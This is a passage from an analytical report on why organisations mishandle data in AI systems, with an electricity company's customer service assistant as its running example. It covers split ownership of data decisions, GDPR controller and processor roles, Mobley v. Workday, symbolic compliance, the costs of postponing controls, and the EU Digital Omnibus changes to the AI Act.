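| Decision | Who holds part of it | Ownership | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data source:** which files the assistant searches | The head of customer service owns the complaints, and IT chooses the folders | Two owners | IT connects a whole folder, complaints included |
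| **Legal basis:** which ground in data protection law permits the use | Legal counsel interprets the law, and the data protection officer advises | No owner | The project team mistakes advice for approval |
| **Access:** who may see which passages | The head of customer service sets the access list, and IT configures the index | Two owners | The index does not match the list |
| **Log retention:** how long to keep questions and answers | IT stores the company's logs, and the vendor stores its own | No owner | Both keep whatever period the software came with |
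| **Reuse for training:** whether the vendor may train on the company's data | Legal counsel negotiates the contract | Owner without power | Counsel can forbid reuse but cannot check for it |
| **Deletion requests:** what to erase, and where | The data protection team replies to the customer | Owner without power | The team can't reach copies in the index or the vendor's logs |
| **Breach notice:** whether and when to tell the regulator | The security chief investigates, and legal counsel notifies | Two owners | Each waits for the other |
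| **Change of model:** when to accept a new version | An IT manager runs the assistant | Owner without power | The vendor changes the model, and the manager finds out later |

The company could settle five of these decisions by itself, at little cost. Someone senior has to decide the legal basis and write a retention rule for the logs. For the data source, access and breach notice, where two people each have a claim, the company needs to state whose decision prevails.

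Breach notice is the most urgent of these because it has a deadline. The GDPR generally gives a controller 72 hours after it learns of a breach to notify the regulator, and requires a processor to tell the controller without undue delay. If the vendor emails an IT manager about a breach on Friday evening and the company's lawyers hear about it on Monday afternoon, the company has a few hours left to notify the regulator.

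Naming an owner helps much less with the other three. Legal counsel already owns the question of reuse for training, but needs a right to audit the vendor or technical evidence of what it does with the data. The data protection team needs a way to delete records from the vendor's systems. The IT manager needs notice of a new model, time to test it, and preferably the option of keeping the old one for a while. A new version might repeat health details that the old one left out. Cobbe and colleagues note that a fault in a supplier's service can spread to every application that relies on it, and customers may notice only when their own product behaves oddly. The vendor must agree to all three remedies, and is more likely to do so for a large customer.

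### How controller and processor duties fit the chain

In principle, European data protection law covers all of this. The electricity company is the controller, the vendor is its processor, and the firm that supplies the model is another processor. The electricity company has to justify the use of the data, answer deletion requests and report breaches, and the other two have to help it.

The roles become less certain if the vendor studies the company's logs to improve its product, because the vendor is then probably a controller for that use. But Cobbe and colleagues report that suppliers' contracts typically describe them as processors even then. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh the contract, but no one establishes the facts until someone brings a case or persuades a regulator to investigate. Until then, a customer who wants her complaint removed from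 the vendor's training data may not know which company to ask.

The law also assumes that a processor follows the controller's instructions, but the electricity company's instructions may only be a choice between settings the vendor offers. The vendor decides how the assistant searches, what it logs and when the model changes. The court has ruled that an organisation can be a controller without access to the data if it influences how others use them, so some vendors might be controllers for more of the processing than they admit. It has also ruled that controllers are not normally responsible for parts of the chain they do not influence. Joint controllers have to agree how to divide their duties, which is hard to imagine for an electricity company and a model developer that have never dealt with each other.

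A company remains responsible for an AI agent that acts by itself. Reed and colleagues reason that a controller decides why and how data is used, and that choosing an agent is such a decision. The company therefore can't blame the agent for opening records that nobody told it to open. So the law often identifies a responsible organisation clearly enough, even when that organisation had no practical way to prevent the problem.

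Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for placing duties on customers who could not fulfil them. The final act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document training and testing and to pass information to firms that build on their models. According to Reed and colleagues, this information is necessarily general. A developer can describe known biases in its training data, but can't predict how those biases will affect one bank's customers in Frankfurt and another's in London.

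British financial rules described by Reed and colleagues go further. A firm that outsources IT must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms to financial customers. This is fairly good evidence that buyers are weak partly because each negotiates alone, and that a regulator can strengthen them by requiring them all to get the same terms. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist such terms for agents, whose actions are harder to predict.

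### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit shows how a court can handle the split in responsibility between a buyer and a vendor. It concerns hiring decisions and rests on discrimination law, so it sets no rule about who must protect or delete data.

According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that he was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday but none of the employers, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

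Workday replied that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Those laws apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent, because its customers had delegated part of their hiring to it. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to.

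At this stage the court has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order did not find that the software discriminated. But it rejected the idea that a vendor escapes these laws simply by selling software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Lin described the software as "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating to software from delegating to a person.

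Agency law usually requires that the employer can control the agent, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang argues that employers still have enough control because they can cancel the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. The electricity company has similar powers over its assistant, so it has more control than the argument about supply chains may suggest. Chang would not extend liability to a vendor that only provides a tool, such as a database that does not score anyone. This is Chang's reading of the law, which other courts need not adopt.

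In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claims as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that Workday can later present evidence that the applicants' situations are too different for a collective action. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The court ruled on that round of arguments on 6 March, and Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* says the order changed very little. Later that month Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial.

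Mobley's case counts partly against the view that divided responsibility leaves nobody answerable. If his theory succeeds, the vendor and its customers could both be liable. But he filed the suit in February 2023, and it took almost 17 months to establish that he could sue the vendor. A company that has to decide today how long its vendor may keep logs can't wait for litigation to settle who is responsible.

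### Agents with accounts of their own

An agent that pays refunds needs a machine identity in the payment system, which is an account or credential that software uses to identify itself and gain access. *Who Governs the Machine?* cites an estimate that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to one. The estimate includes ordinary scheduled jobs and connections between programs, so it is not a count of AI agents, but it shows that companies were already creating far more machine accounts than any manager could review by hand.

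A manager is normally responsible for an employee's account, and the company closes it when the employee leaves. An agent's account has no similar point at which it would be closed. Suppose an engineer at the electricity company creates an account for the refund agent and moves to another job a year later, while the agent keeps working. Billing staff think the account belongs to IT, IT thinks it belongs to the vendor, and the vendor says, correctly, that the electricity company granted the permissions, so nobody is likely to check whether the agent still needs to read complaints.

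Agents can also pass work to other agents. The refund agent might lend a second agent a credential to check the meter readings. *Who Governs the Machine?* argues that companies rarely verify such handovers cryptographically and rarely decide who is responsible for them. After a wrong refund, the log may show only that an authorised account made the payment.

People who hold this view propose practical remedies. A company can grant access for a single task and withdraw it when the task ends, and it can record every handover between agents so that investigators can reconstruct the chain. The electricity company could also require every agent's account to have a named employee as its owner, and disable the account if that employee leaves and nobody takes over.

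The paper's evidence of damage is weaker. It attributes losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to an "ungoverned automated agent", but the cause was a faulty update to security software, not an AI agent with too much access. The case for naming owners doesn't depend on that example, since a forgotten account with permission to pay refunds is a risk.

### One named owner

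The obvious remedy is to make one person, perhaps a chief AI officer, accountable for all of a company's AI. At the electricity company, this person could decide the legal basis and how long to keep logs, and settle disagreements between IT and customer service. They could also refuse to buy the assistant unless the vendor accepted an audit, which no one listed in the table could do alone.

Many organisations have tried something similar. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a 2026 report by the audit firm Schellman, which found that 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer. Yet the person in that role often couldn't halt a deployment when a risk appeared. They have much the same weakness as the data protection officer, but no legal protection from dismissal.

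Schellman's figure does not show whether these organisations govern data better than those that divide the work. A simple comparison could mislead, because companies that use a lot of AI are more likely to appoint a chief AI officer and also have more chances for something to go wrong. A fairer comparison would match companies by size and AI use, and measure how many of their systems have completed impact assessments or how long they take to fulfil a deletion request.

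Holding named managers accountable, as British finance does, may not give them control over AI systems that they can't inspect. The financial regulator can penalise certain named senior managers if they breach its conduct rules, so they have a strong reason to know what their departments are doing. But Reed and colleagues point out that a 2026 review for the regulator, the Mills Review, saw a potential gap when firms delegate decisions to AI. The regulator may be unable to tell who was responsible in practice, and the responsible manager may be unable to exercise meaningful control.

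A single owner can also become a bottleneck. Suppose a chief AI officer can review an average of ten proposals a month, and that proposals arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length. A standard queueing formula gives the average time from submission to decision as 1/(10 − a) months, where a is the average number of proposals that arrive each month. The average time is two weeks with eight proposals a month, one month with nine, and two months with nine and a half. A small increase in the use of AI can therefore double the delay, and employees facing a two-month wait are more likely to use a chatbot without asking.

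The chief AI officer also can't know every set of records as well as the people who work with them. The head of customer service, for example, is much more likely to know that complaints often mention illnesses. A sensible compromise would leave most decisions with such people and give the chief AI officer the power to settle disputes, set minimum terms for suppliers and stop a deployment. Routine changes would then not have to wait for the chief AI officer's approval. Each of the eight decisions would still need its own named owner, because a chief AI officer who is nominally responsible for everything may just take the blame for other people's choices.

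Divided responsibility explains the vendor's side of the table well. A company can't delete data it can't reach, even if it appoints someone to be responsible. It is a weaker explanation for the five decisions the company controls, since senior managers could assign all of them in one meeting. They may not have realised these decisions existed, or they may have preferred not to ask. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its AI closely creates evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors it can plausibly claim ignorance. If managers leave a decision without an owner for that reason, the confusion results from their reluctance to govern AI, and a new organisation chart won't fix it.

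## The view that organisations postpone duties they already have

On this view, most organisations that mishandle data in AI systems know their duties and could meet them. They delay because managers reward a fast launch and rarely reward careful work on data.

The electricity company's assistant shows why this view is plausible. An engineer could probably block marketing staff's access to the complaints in the search index in a few weeks, and limiting how long the logs are kept would take less time. The impact assessment has been a legal duty since 2018. These steps need no scientific advance, but they delay the launch, and the customers who benefit will probably never hear about them.

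The explanation fits a particular failure only if people knew about the duty, could have carried it out, and gained something by waiting. Interviews with people who build AI provide plenty of evidence about what they knew and how they were rewarded, but less about whether they could have carried out the duties.

### Neglected data work in 2020

AI developers neglected data well before companies connected chatbots to their files. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews between May and July 2020 with 53 people who built AI for uses with serious consequences, such as diagnosing cancer, approving loans and preventing poaching. Twenty-three of them worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

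The researchers, who all worked at Google, looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with data causes further problems later. They found that 92% of participants had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

Participants mostly knew that data mattered but gained little from working on it. New models led to publications and jobs, while hardly anyone tracked improvements to data. Clients expected impressive results and were reluctant to pay for good data collection. Conflicting rewards contributed to cascades for 32.1% of participants. One startup founder described a community health worker in India who lost interest in recording data well because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the data.

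Poor documentation caused data cascades for 20.8% of practitioners. A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators who didn't understand the context changed the data's format. By contrast, an aquaculture team kept notes so thorough that they included the time of a lunch break, which helped the team save much of a dataset.

Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that early action could often have prevented data cascades. The postponement view depends on this claim, but the claim rests on participants' own accounts, and the study did not compare careful teams with careless ones. The most common cause, affecting 54.7% of participants, was contact with an unpredictable physical world, such as wind moving a traffic camera, which is harder to blame on neglect. The study also concerns the quality of data more than permission to use it. It is good evidence that work on models was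 rewarded more than work on data, but weaker evidence that organisations knowingly neglected legal duties.

### Later studies of time, budget and pressure

Later research suggests that the rewards have not changed much. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work, including privacy, a lower priority than other AI development. The count doesn't show how many companies do this, and only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. People who do such work may also be inclined to think it deserves a bigger budget. Still, so many similar accounts are hard to dismiss.

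In all 12 interviews for *We'll Fix It Later*, a study of educational technology (Nair and Greenstadt, 2026), people recognised that privacy was important but put it off. The co-founder of a former startup had planned to add security once the first trials were running. A product manager described having to make a "business case" for privacy by showing that it would improve students' results, growth or future funding. Users commented on how easy the products were to use but rarely on privacy, so staff could take their silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

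Each of these decisions can look sensible on its own. Using a cloud provider's standard settings costs less than privacy engineering, and waiting for complaints costs less than searching for problems.

Nair and Greenstadt also gave the public policies of 48 platforms scores out of 10. American school platforms averaged 7.47, compared with 5.50 for American platforms for universities and adult learners. The school platforms did especially well on children's consent, which American law regulates directly, but had no comparable advantage on AI or accountability. Sixteen of the 48 platforms had visible AI features but disclosed nothing meaningful about them.

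This suggests that companies can do the work when a specific rule requires it. But the scores measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. The rules on consent are also both clearer and easier to enforce, so the result can't show whether companies responded to the threat of a penalty or understood better what to do.

Documentation follows a similar pattern. *SPHERE* (2025) cites interviews by Heger and colleagues (2022) in which many machine learning practitioners thought documenting datasets took time from more important tasks, and some wrote as little as possible. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets and found that instructions for use were the most complete part, while information on how the data was generated and maintained was very poor. Instructions help a dataset attract users,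 while a record of its origins mainly helps people who later check whether the dataset was used properly.

Competition may add to the pressure. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and argues that competition affects how much practical authority ethical oversight has. It proposes judging governance by how well it holds up under such pressure.

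Senior managers often seem to know that their organisations' AI governance falls short. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports a 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 business leaders by Grant Thornton, a consultancy that advises companies in this field. In it, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, but only 11% named risk and compliance as the function that most needed attention. A leader who named another function might still want better compliance, so the survey is better evidence of awareness than of deliberate neglect.

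### Symbolic compliance

Some companies write a policy and appoint a committee but go on using data much as before. This is symbolic compliance, which means having a policy, office or procedure mainly to show it to others.

The idea comes from research on discrimination at work. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) examined what American employers did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nearly all companies adopted policies against discrimination, but women and minorities remained underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. Symbolic compliance is more likely where the law is ambiguous, nobody clearly measures results, and intermediaries such as lawyers interpret the law for the company.

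In Edelman's account, the process starts with a law that has a broad aim, such as equal opportunity. Lawyers and personnel managers treat the law as a lawsuit risk and create policies and complaint procedures to reduce that risk. The company then uses those procedures to handle, and sometimes to discourage, employees' complaints. Eventually judges treat the existence of the procedures as evidence that the company acted fairly.

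Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, particularly when plaintiffs had little influence. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* adds that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures uncritically. Employers with good procedures may discriminate less, so some of those victories were probably deserved.

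Waldman (2020) argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that the same thing is happening to privacy law. The GDPR addresses risks to people, but corporate lawyers told Waldman that companies' programmes often focus on fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. An impact assessment written that way might consider whether the regulator would object to the electricity company's assistant, but not how a customer would feel if a neighbour who works in its marketing department learned that she was ill. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

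Outside review can also become symbolic. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Google to get regular privacy assessments from an independent assessor. According to Waldman, the redacted public version of the 2012 report supported its main conclusions with Google's own statements. The assessor may have seen more than that version shows, but readers could not check this.

Waldman accepts that some privacy work is more than a performance. Many privacy professionals push for real protection, and a policy can change behaviour if managers take it seriously. In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman notes that companies have spent millions of dollars and hired thousands of people to work on privacy. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) likewise argues, in response to Edelman, that compliance shaped by managers is not always harmful. But Frimpong proposes that regulatory pressure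 leads companies to add visible structures without a matching increase in control, so more law may not solve the problem by itself.

### How to recognise honest delay

A missing control looks much the same whether a company is working on it or never intends to install it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) argues that a gap between stated principles and daily practice separates ethics washing from genuine action. But an organisation that is working on its controls and is behind schedule has such a gap too, so an investigator needs to know how it behaves until the gap is closed.

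The electricity company's use of its AI in the meantime is probably the most useful evidence of whether it is sincere. A sincere company could leave complaints out of the index until the permissions worked, or let only complaint handlers use the assistant. If it gives everyone access and promises to add permissions later, the promise is weak evidence because the company gives up nothing by making it.

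A backlog that a company intends to clear should also shrink. It should have a budget, a deadline and a person responsible for it, and the company should rarely miss a deadline without explaining why. A review committee that has examined 50 projects should be able to name some that it changed or stopped. If it can't, the projects may all have been excellent, but more likely the committee has no real influence.

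In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* used technical tests to examine more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store after the ruling, and found differences between companies' privacy policies and the data transfers their apps actually made. It argues that studies relying on companies' own reports may understate violations.

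A small developer may not know what another company's code sends abroad, so such a difference does not prove bad faith. Repeating the test after telling the developer would be more informative. A developer who then stops the transfer probably did not know about it, while one who only rewrites the privacy policy is harder to excuse. The electricity company could run a similar test by logging in as a marketing employee and asking the assistant about customers' illnesses.

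### When postponing saves money

A company can have a financial reason to postpone a control even if its managers think the control is a good idea. If C is the cost of the control, p the probability of a penalty or other loss without it, and L the size of that loss, the company saves money by postponing when:

C > p × L

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that enforcing permissions in the assistant's index costs the electricity company £60,000 a year in staff time and removes the risk. Without enforcement, there is a 40% chance each year that an employee will read complaints they should not see. If that happens, there is a 5% chance that outsiders find out, and the company then loses £2 million in fines, compensation and lost business. The chance of a loss in any year is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%, so the expected loss is £40,000. The company therefore saves an average of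 £20,000 a year by not enforcing permissions.

| Chance that outsiders detect an incident | Chance of a loss each year | Expected yearly loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | £40,000 | Postpone |
| 7.5% | 3% | £60,000 | No difference |
| 12.5% | 5% | £100,000 | Install the control |
| 25% | 10% | £200,000 | Install the control |

The decision changes once detection passes 7.5%, even though incidents are no more common and the penalty is no larger. A larger penalty would also change it. With detection at 5%, the company would break even if the loss were £3 million. In practice detection may well be low, because companies know far more about their own use of data than customers or regulators do. Lancieri argues that this difference in knowledge helps companies act strategically and undermine data protection law.

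The calculation leaves out harm to customers unless the company has to pay for it. If an incident caused customers £300,000 of harm, the expected harm would be £120,000 a year, twice the cost of the control, and the company would still save money by waiting. Nair and Greenstadt make a similar point about students, who often suffer the consequences of a privacy failure instead of the company that caused it.

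A manager may have even less reason to act. If she sees a 50% chance that she will change jobs before any loss appears, she may count only half of it, and the chance of detection would have to reach 15% before the control seemed worthwhile to her. The calculation also comes out the same every year, so a one-year delay can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Companies save less by postponing work that they have to do only once. If the control cost £60,000 once and interest rates were 8%, postponing it for a year would save £4,800 in interest, far less than the expected loss of £40,000. Yet companies also postpone one-off work, such as the first impact assessment for a new product. They may value their engineers' time much more before a launch, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. Or they may never have compared the costs, in which case a higher chance of detection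 might not change their behaviour until they noticed it.

### Which delays are excusable

Some duties are unclear when the use of data is new. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. One, who worked on large models, said it could be impossible to tell which training data was legal, and that this could halt work. Another said a court could ask why a model still predicts a person's details after the company has deleted that person's record.

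Uncertainty of this kind excuses some mistakes about the legal status of training data or what counts as deletion from a model, but not giving marketing staff access to complaints or keeping logs forever, which existing rules cover. It also doesn't excuse a missing impact assessment, because uncertainty about a new use is a good reason to write one. The practitioner who worried about the legality of training data also said that the organisation used only data that had passed its checks, which shows that an organisation can respond to an unclear duty by leaving the data out.

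Lack of skilled staff is a better excuse for some organisations than for others. Deng and colleagues found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise to do it, and one study they reviewed found that practitioners often didn't understand basic privacy techniques. Nair and Greenstadt interviewed a teacher whose school had no specialist in AI or privacy and relied mainly on the principal for technical help. A school like that can hardly test whether a supplier's model has memorised its pupils' records.

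Nair and Greenstadt distinguish organisations that lack staff or money from companies that collect extra data because their product depends on it. A shortage of specialists excuses poor technical testing by a school or a small charity. It is a much less convincing excuse for a company that has just hired 20 engineers to build the product, and it doesn't excuse anyone for failing to name an owner or set a retention period. An organisation with too few staff to govern a system can choose a simpler one.

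Waiting can be reasonable while tools are improving. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners were not very familiar with publicly available fairness-testing tools before 2022, but since 2023 many have used them and adapted them to their own work. Recent studies also describe more companies with compulsory checklists and internal audits. A company that postponed building its own testing software in 2021 may therefore have avoided wasting money, and some of the organisations in earlier studies may have delayed in good faith.

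That reasoning applies to choosing a particular tool, especially if the company can easily undo what it does in the meantime. The electricity company could try a search index with a few complaint handlers while it waits for better software to manage permissions, because it can delete the index afterwards. It would have a much weaker case for fine-tuning a model on complaints now and hoping that someone invents a reliable way to remove them from the model.

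## The view that the law itself causes the delay

Companies that fall behind on their duties often blame the law, sometimes with good reason. On this view, waiting is often a sensible response to bad lawmaking. A manager who builds controls for a draft rule may have to rebuild them when the final text appears, and if two laws conflict, complying with one can mean breaking the other.

The European Union is the best example, because its own legislators have accepted part of the complaint. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, they acknowledged that delays in technical standards and national supervision arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

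### Article 10 and its missing standards

Article 10 is the AI Act's main rule on data. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI that keeps certain products safe. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must comply with the rule.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to manage the data they use to train and test a system. They must know where the data came from and, if it is personal, why it was originally collected. They must also state what the data should measure, look for gaps and harmful biases, and act on what they find. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a provider does not train a model, these rules cover only its test data.

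Suppose the electricity company also sells power in Ireland and develops a model that scores new customers' creditworthiness, to decide who must pay a deposit. That model is high-risk. People over 80 make up 4% of the company's customers but 2% of the model's training data. Article 10 does not set a threshold the company could use to decide whether the data is representative enough.

Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies, are meant to fill such gaps. Regulators presume that a provider who follows them complies with the matching parts of the act. Without such a standard, the company can either pay for more data on older customers, which may turn out to be unnecessary, or carry on and hope that the regulator agrees with its judgment.

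Uncertainty about the deadline made this worse. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 10 was due to apply to systems like the credit model from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. For eight months, companies could not be certain which deadline would apply, although anyone who followed the negotiations would have expected a postponement well before July.

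### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

The changes to the AI Act are now law, but those to data protection are still proposals. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Before the Omnibus | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 for systems such as credit scoring | Due to apply from 2 August 2026 | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for AI in regulated products | Due to apply from 2 August 2027 | Due to apply from 2 August 2028 |
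| Use of sensitive data to test for bias | Allowed for providers of high-risk systems | Allowed for providers and users of any AI system, with the same safeguards |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Definition of personal data in the GDPR | Broad | Unchanged, and member states oppose narrowing it |
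| Training AI on personal data without consent | Often possible, but disputed | Unchanged, though member states want to confirm it in the GDPR |

The regulation also reduces some overlap. The AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and they can now reuse the relevant parts of their GDPR impact assessment. Most requirements for AI in machinery will move into the separate law on machines.

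The negotiations over the GDPR show how hard it can be to plan around a rule that is still changing. The main question is whether AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh the company's reasons. As ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains, the Commission proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that they can. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets.

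In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology could fragment the law. In April 2026 a compromise text rejected Article 88c altogether, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In October, however, member states accepted the article under a new number, 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Daten-Omnibus* that every line could still change before the final agreement.

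Even the new wording has no agreed meaning. Rudl describes a rule that keeps the existing legal ground and people's right to object. But the privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that companies' interests would automatically prevail, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat duties that would apply anyway. A company that wants to fine-tune a model on old complaints could reasonably wait to see who is right.

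Some overlap will probably remain too. The Commission wanted a single European entry point for reporting security incidents, but White reports that member states prefer national ones.

### Testing a credit model for bias

Data protection and AI rules probably conflict most clearly over bias testing. Article 10 will require the electricity company to check whether its credit model treats some groups, such as people with long-term illnesses, unfairly. The GDPR requires the company to hold no more personal data than it needs, and forbids the use of data about health or ethnicity unless an exception applies. A careful company will therefore not have asked new customers about their health.

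Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 1,000 are ill. The model lets 80% of the healthy applicants open an account without a deposit, but only 60% of those who are ill. The company sees just the overall rate:

(9,000 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.6) / 10,000 = 78%

That figure doesn't show the gap. The company might use other records to guess who is ill. If it marks 1,000 people as ill but only half of them are, the rate is 70% for the marked group and about 79% for everyone else, so a gap of 20 percentage points looks like nine. A guess about someone's health can count as sensitive data too, so guessing doesn't avoid the legal problem.

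The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for such tests in exceptional cases. However, this permission was due to start on the same day as the duty to test, so providers could not rely on it while they were preparing. The 2026 regulation moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which already applies. To use it, the company would have to:

1. Establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not reveal the bias.
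2. Collect the health data it needs, replace names with codes, and put technical limits on reuse.
3. Restrict access to authorised staff, document that access, and keep the data away from other parties.
4. Record why the test was strictly necessary.
5. Delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.

Keeping data to a minimum then limits the size of the test but does not prevent it. If the company asked a random 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants about their health and all of them answered, it would expect about 200 to be ill. It could then estimate the gap to within about seven percentage points either way, without health data on the other 8,000. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 20 points.

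When the company retrains the model, it may still have to ask people about their health again, because it has deleted the earlier answers. The ban on access by other parties could also make it hard to hire an outside auditor. But National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such tests only where strictly necessary.

So the law did give companies a reason to postpone bias tests that needed sensitive data, and legislators have now removed most of it.

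### Differing duties in American states

The United States has no general federal law on AI or data protection, so an employer that recruits nationally has to follow several sets of state and city rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it in decisions such as hiring. A Texas law that took effect on the same day prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate, and a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove intent. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

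These duties directly affect data governance. Suppose a company normally deletes unsuccessful job applications after one year. In California it must now keep the relevant records for four years. In Illinois it will probably want data on applicants' race and sex to show that its software has no discriminatory effect, though it might not analyse such data in Texas.

The employer could apply the strictest rule everywhere, but it is unclear which rule is strictest. Keeping every application for four years helps someone who later sues for discrimination, but also leaves more personal data for a thief to steal. The employer could instead label each record with the applicant's location and apply the retention period required there. This takes more work, but a company that already calculates payroll taxes state by state can do it.

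State rules also change. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before any company had to comply, so companies that had prepared early gained little.

### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

Frimpong's Governance Inversion Hypothesis is that more regulation of complex AI can leave an organisation with more governance on paper but less control over its systems. This is a more radical claim than that the law is slow or confusing. Governance inversion differs from symbolic compliance because new committees make things worse rather than merely failing to help.

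Frimpong proposes four mechanisms, which the electricity company can illustrate. The company responds to a new law by creating an AI committee from five departments, which fragments authority over the customer service assistant. The committee is a symbolic structure because it publishes principles and reports but cannot stop a product. To meet the documentation requirements, the company buys compliance software and a ready-made model, and control passes to vendors. The fourth mechanism is paralysis. When the assistant starts telling billing staff about customers' illnesses one Monday, several people notice, but each is afraid to switch it off without the others' approval, so it keeps running until the committee meets on Thursday.

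The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and does not test it. Frimpong calls its six propositions exploratory and does not claim that inversion happens in every organisation.

There are reasons to doubt this view. Companies buy models from vendors mainly because building them is expensive, and they would do so without any regulation. British financial rules helped banks get better contract terms from their IT suppliers, which is evidence against it. A simple comparison between sectors would also mislead, because banks have both more rules and more complicated systems than most companies.

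A test would need data on the same organisations over several years. Researchers would have to record how many committees each organisation has, how many people must agree before it can stop an AI system, how much of its AI comes from vendors, and what its contracts allow it to inspect. Frimpong suggests combining such measures into an index. The most useful single measure might come from a drill in which researchers ask a company to withdraw a harmless feature and time how long it takes.

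They could then compare companies that a new rule covers with similar companies it does not. Suppose the average drill takes 10 hours in both groups before the rule, and afterwards takes 16 hours in the covered companies and 13 in the others. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the rule could account for about three of the six extra hours in the covered companies. If the covered companies added committees and became faster, the hypothesis would be wrong about them.

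Researchers should also decide in advance which companies the hypothesis applies to, because a supporter could otherwise explain away any negative result by saying that the companies did not fit. Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where AI is complex, vendors are important and internal authority is weak. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules leaves researchers about a year to take the first measurements.

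### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence of what happens when legislators pass a specific rule. It covers automated tools that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

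The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign, although the city's law sets no pass mark.

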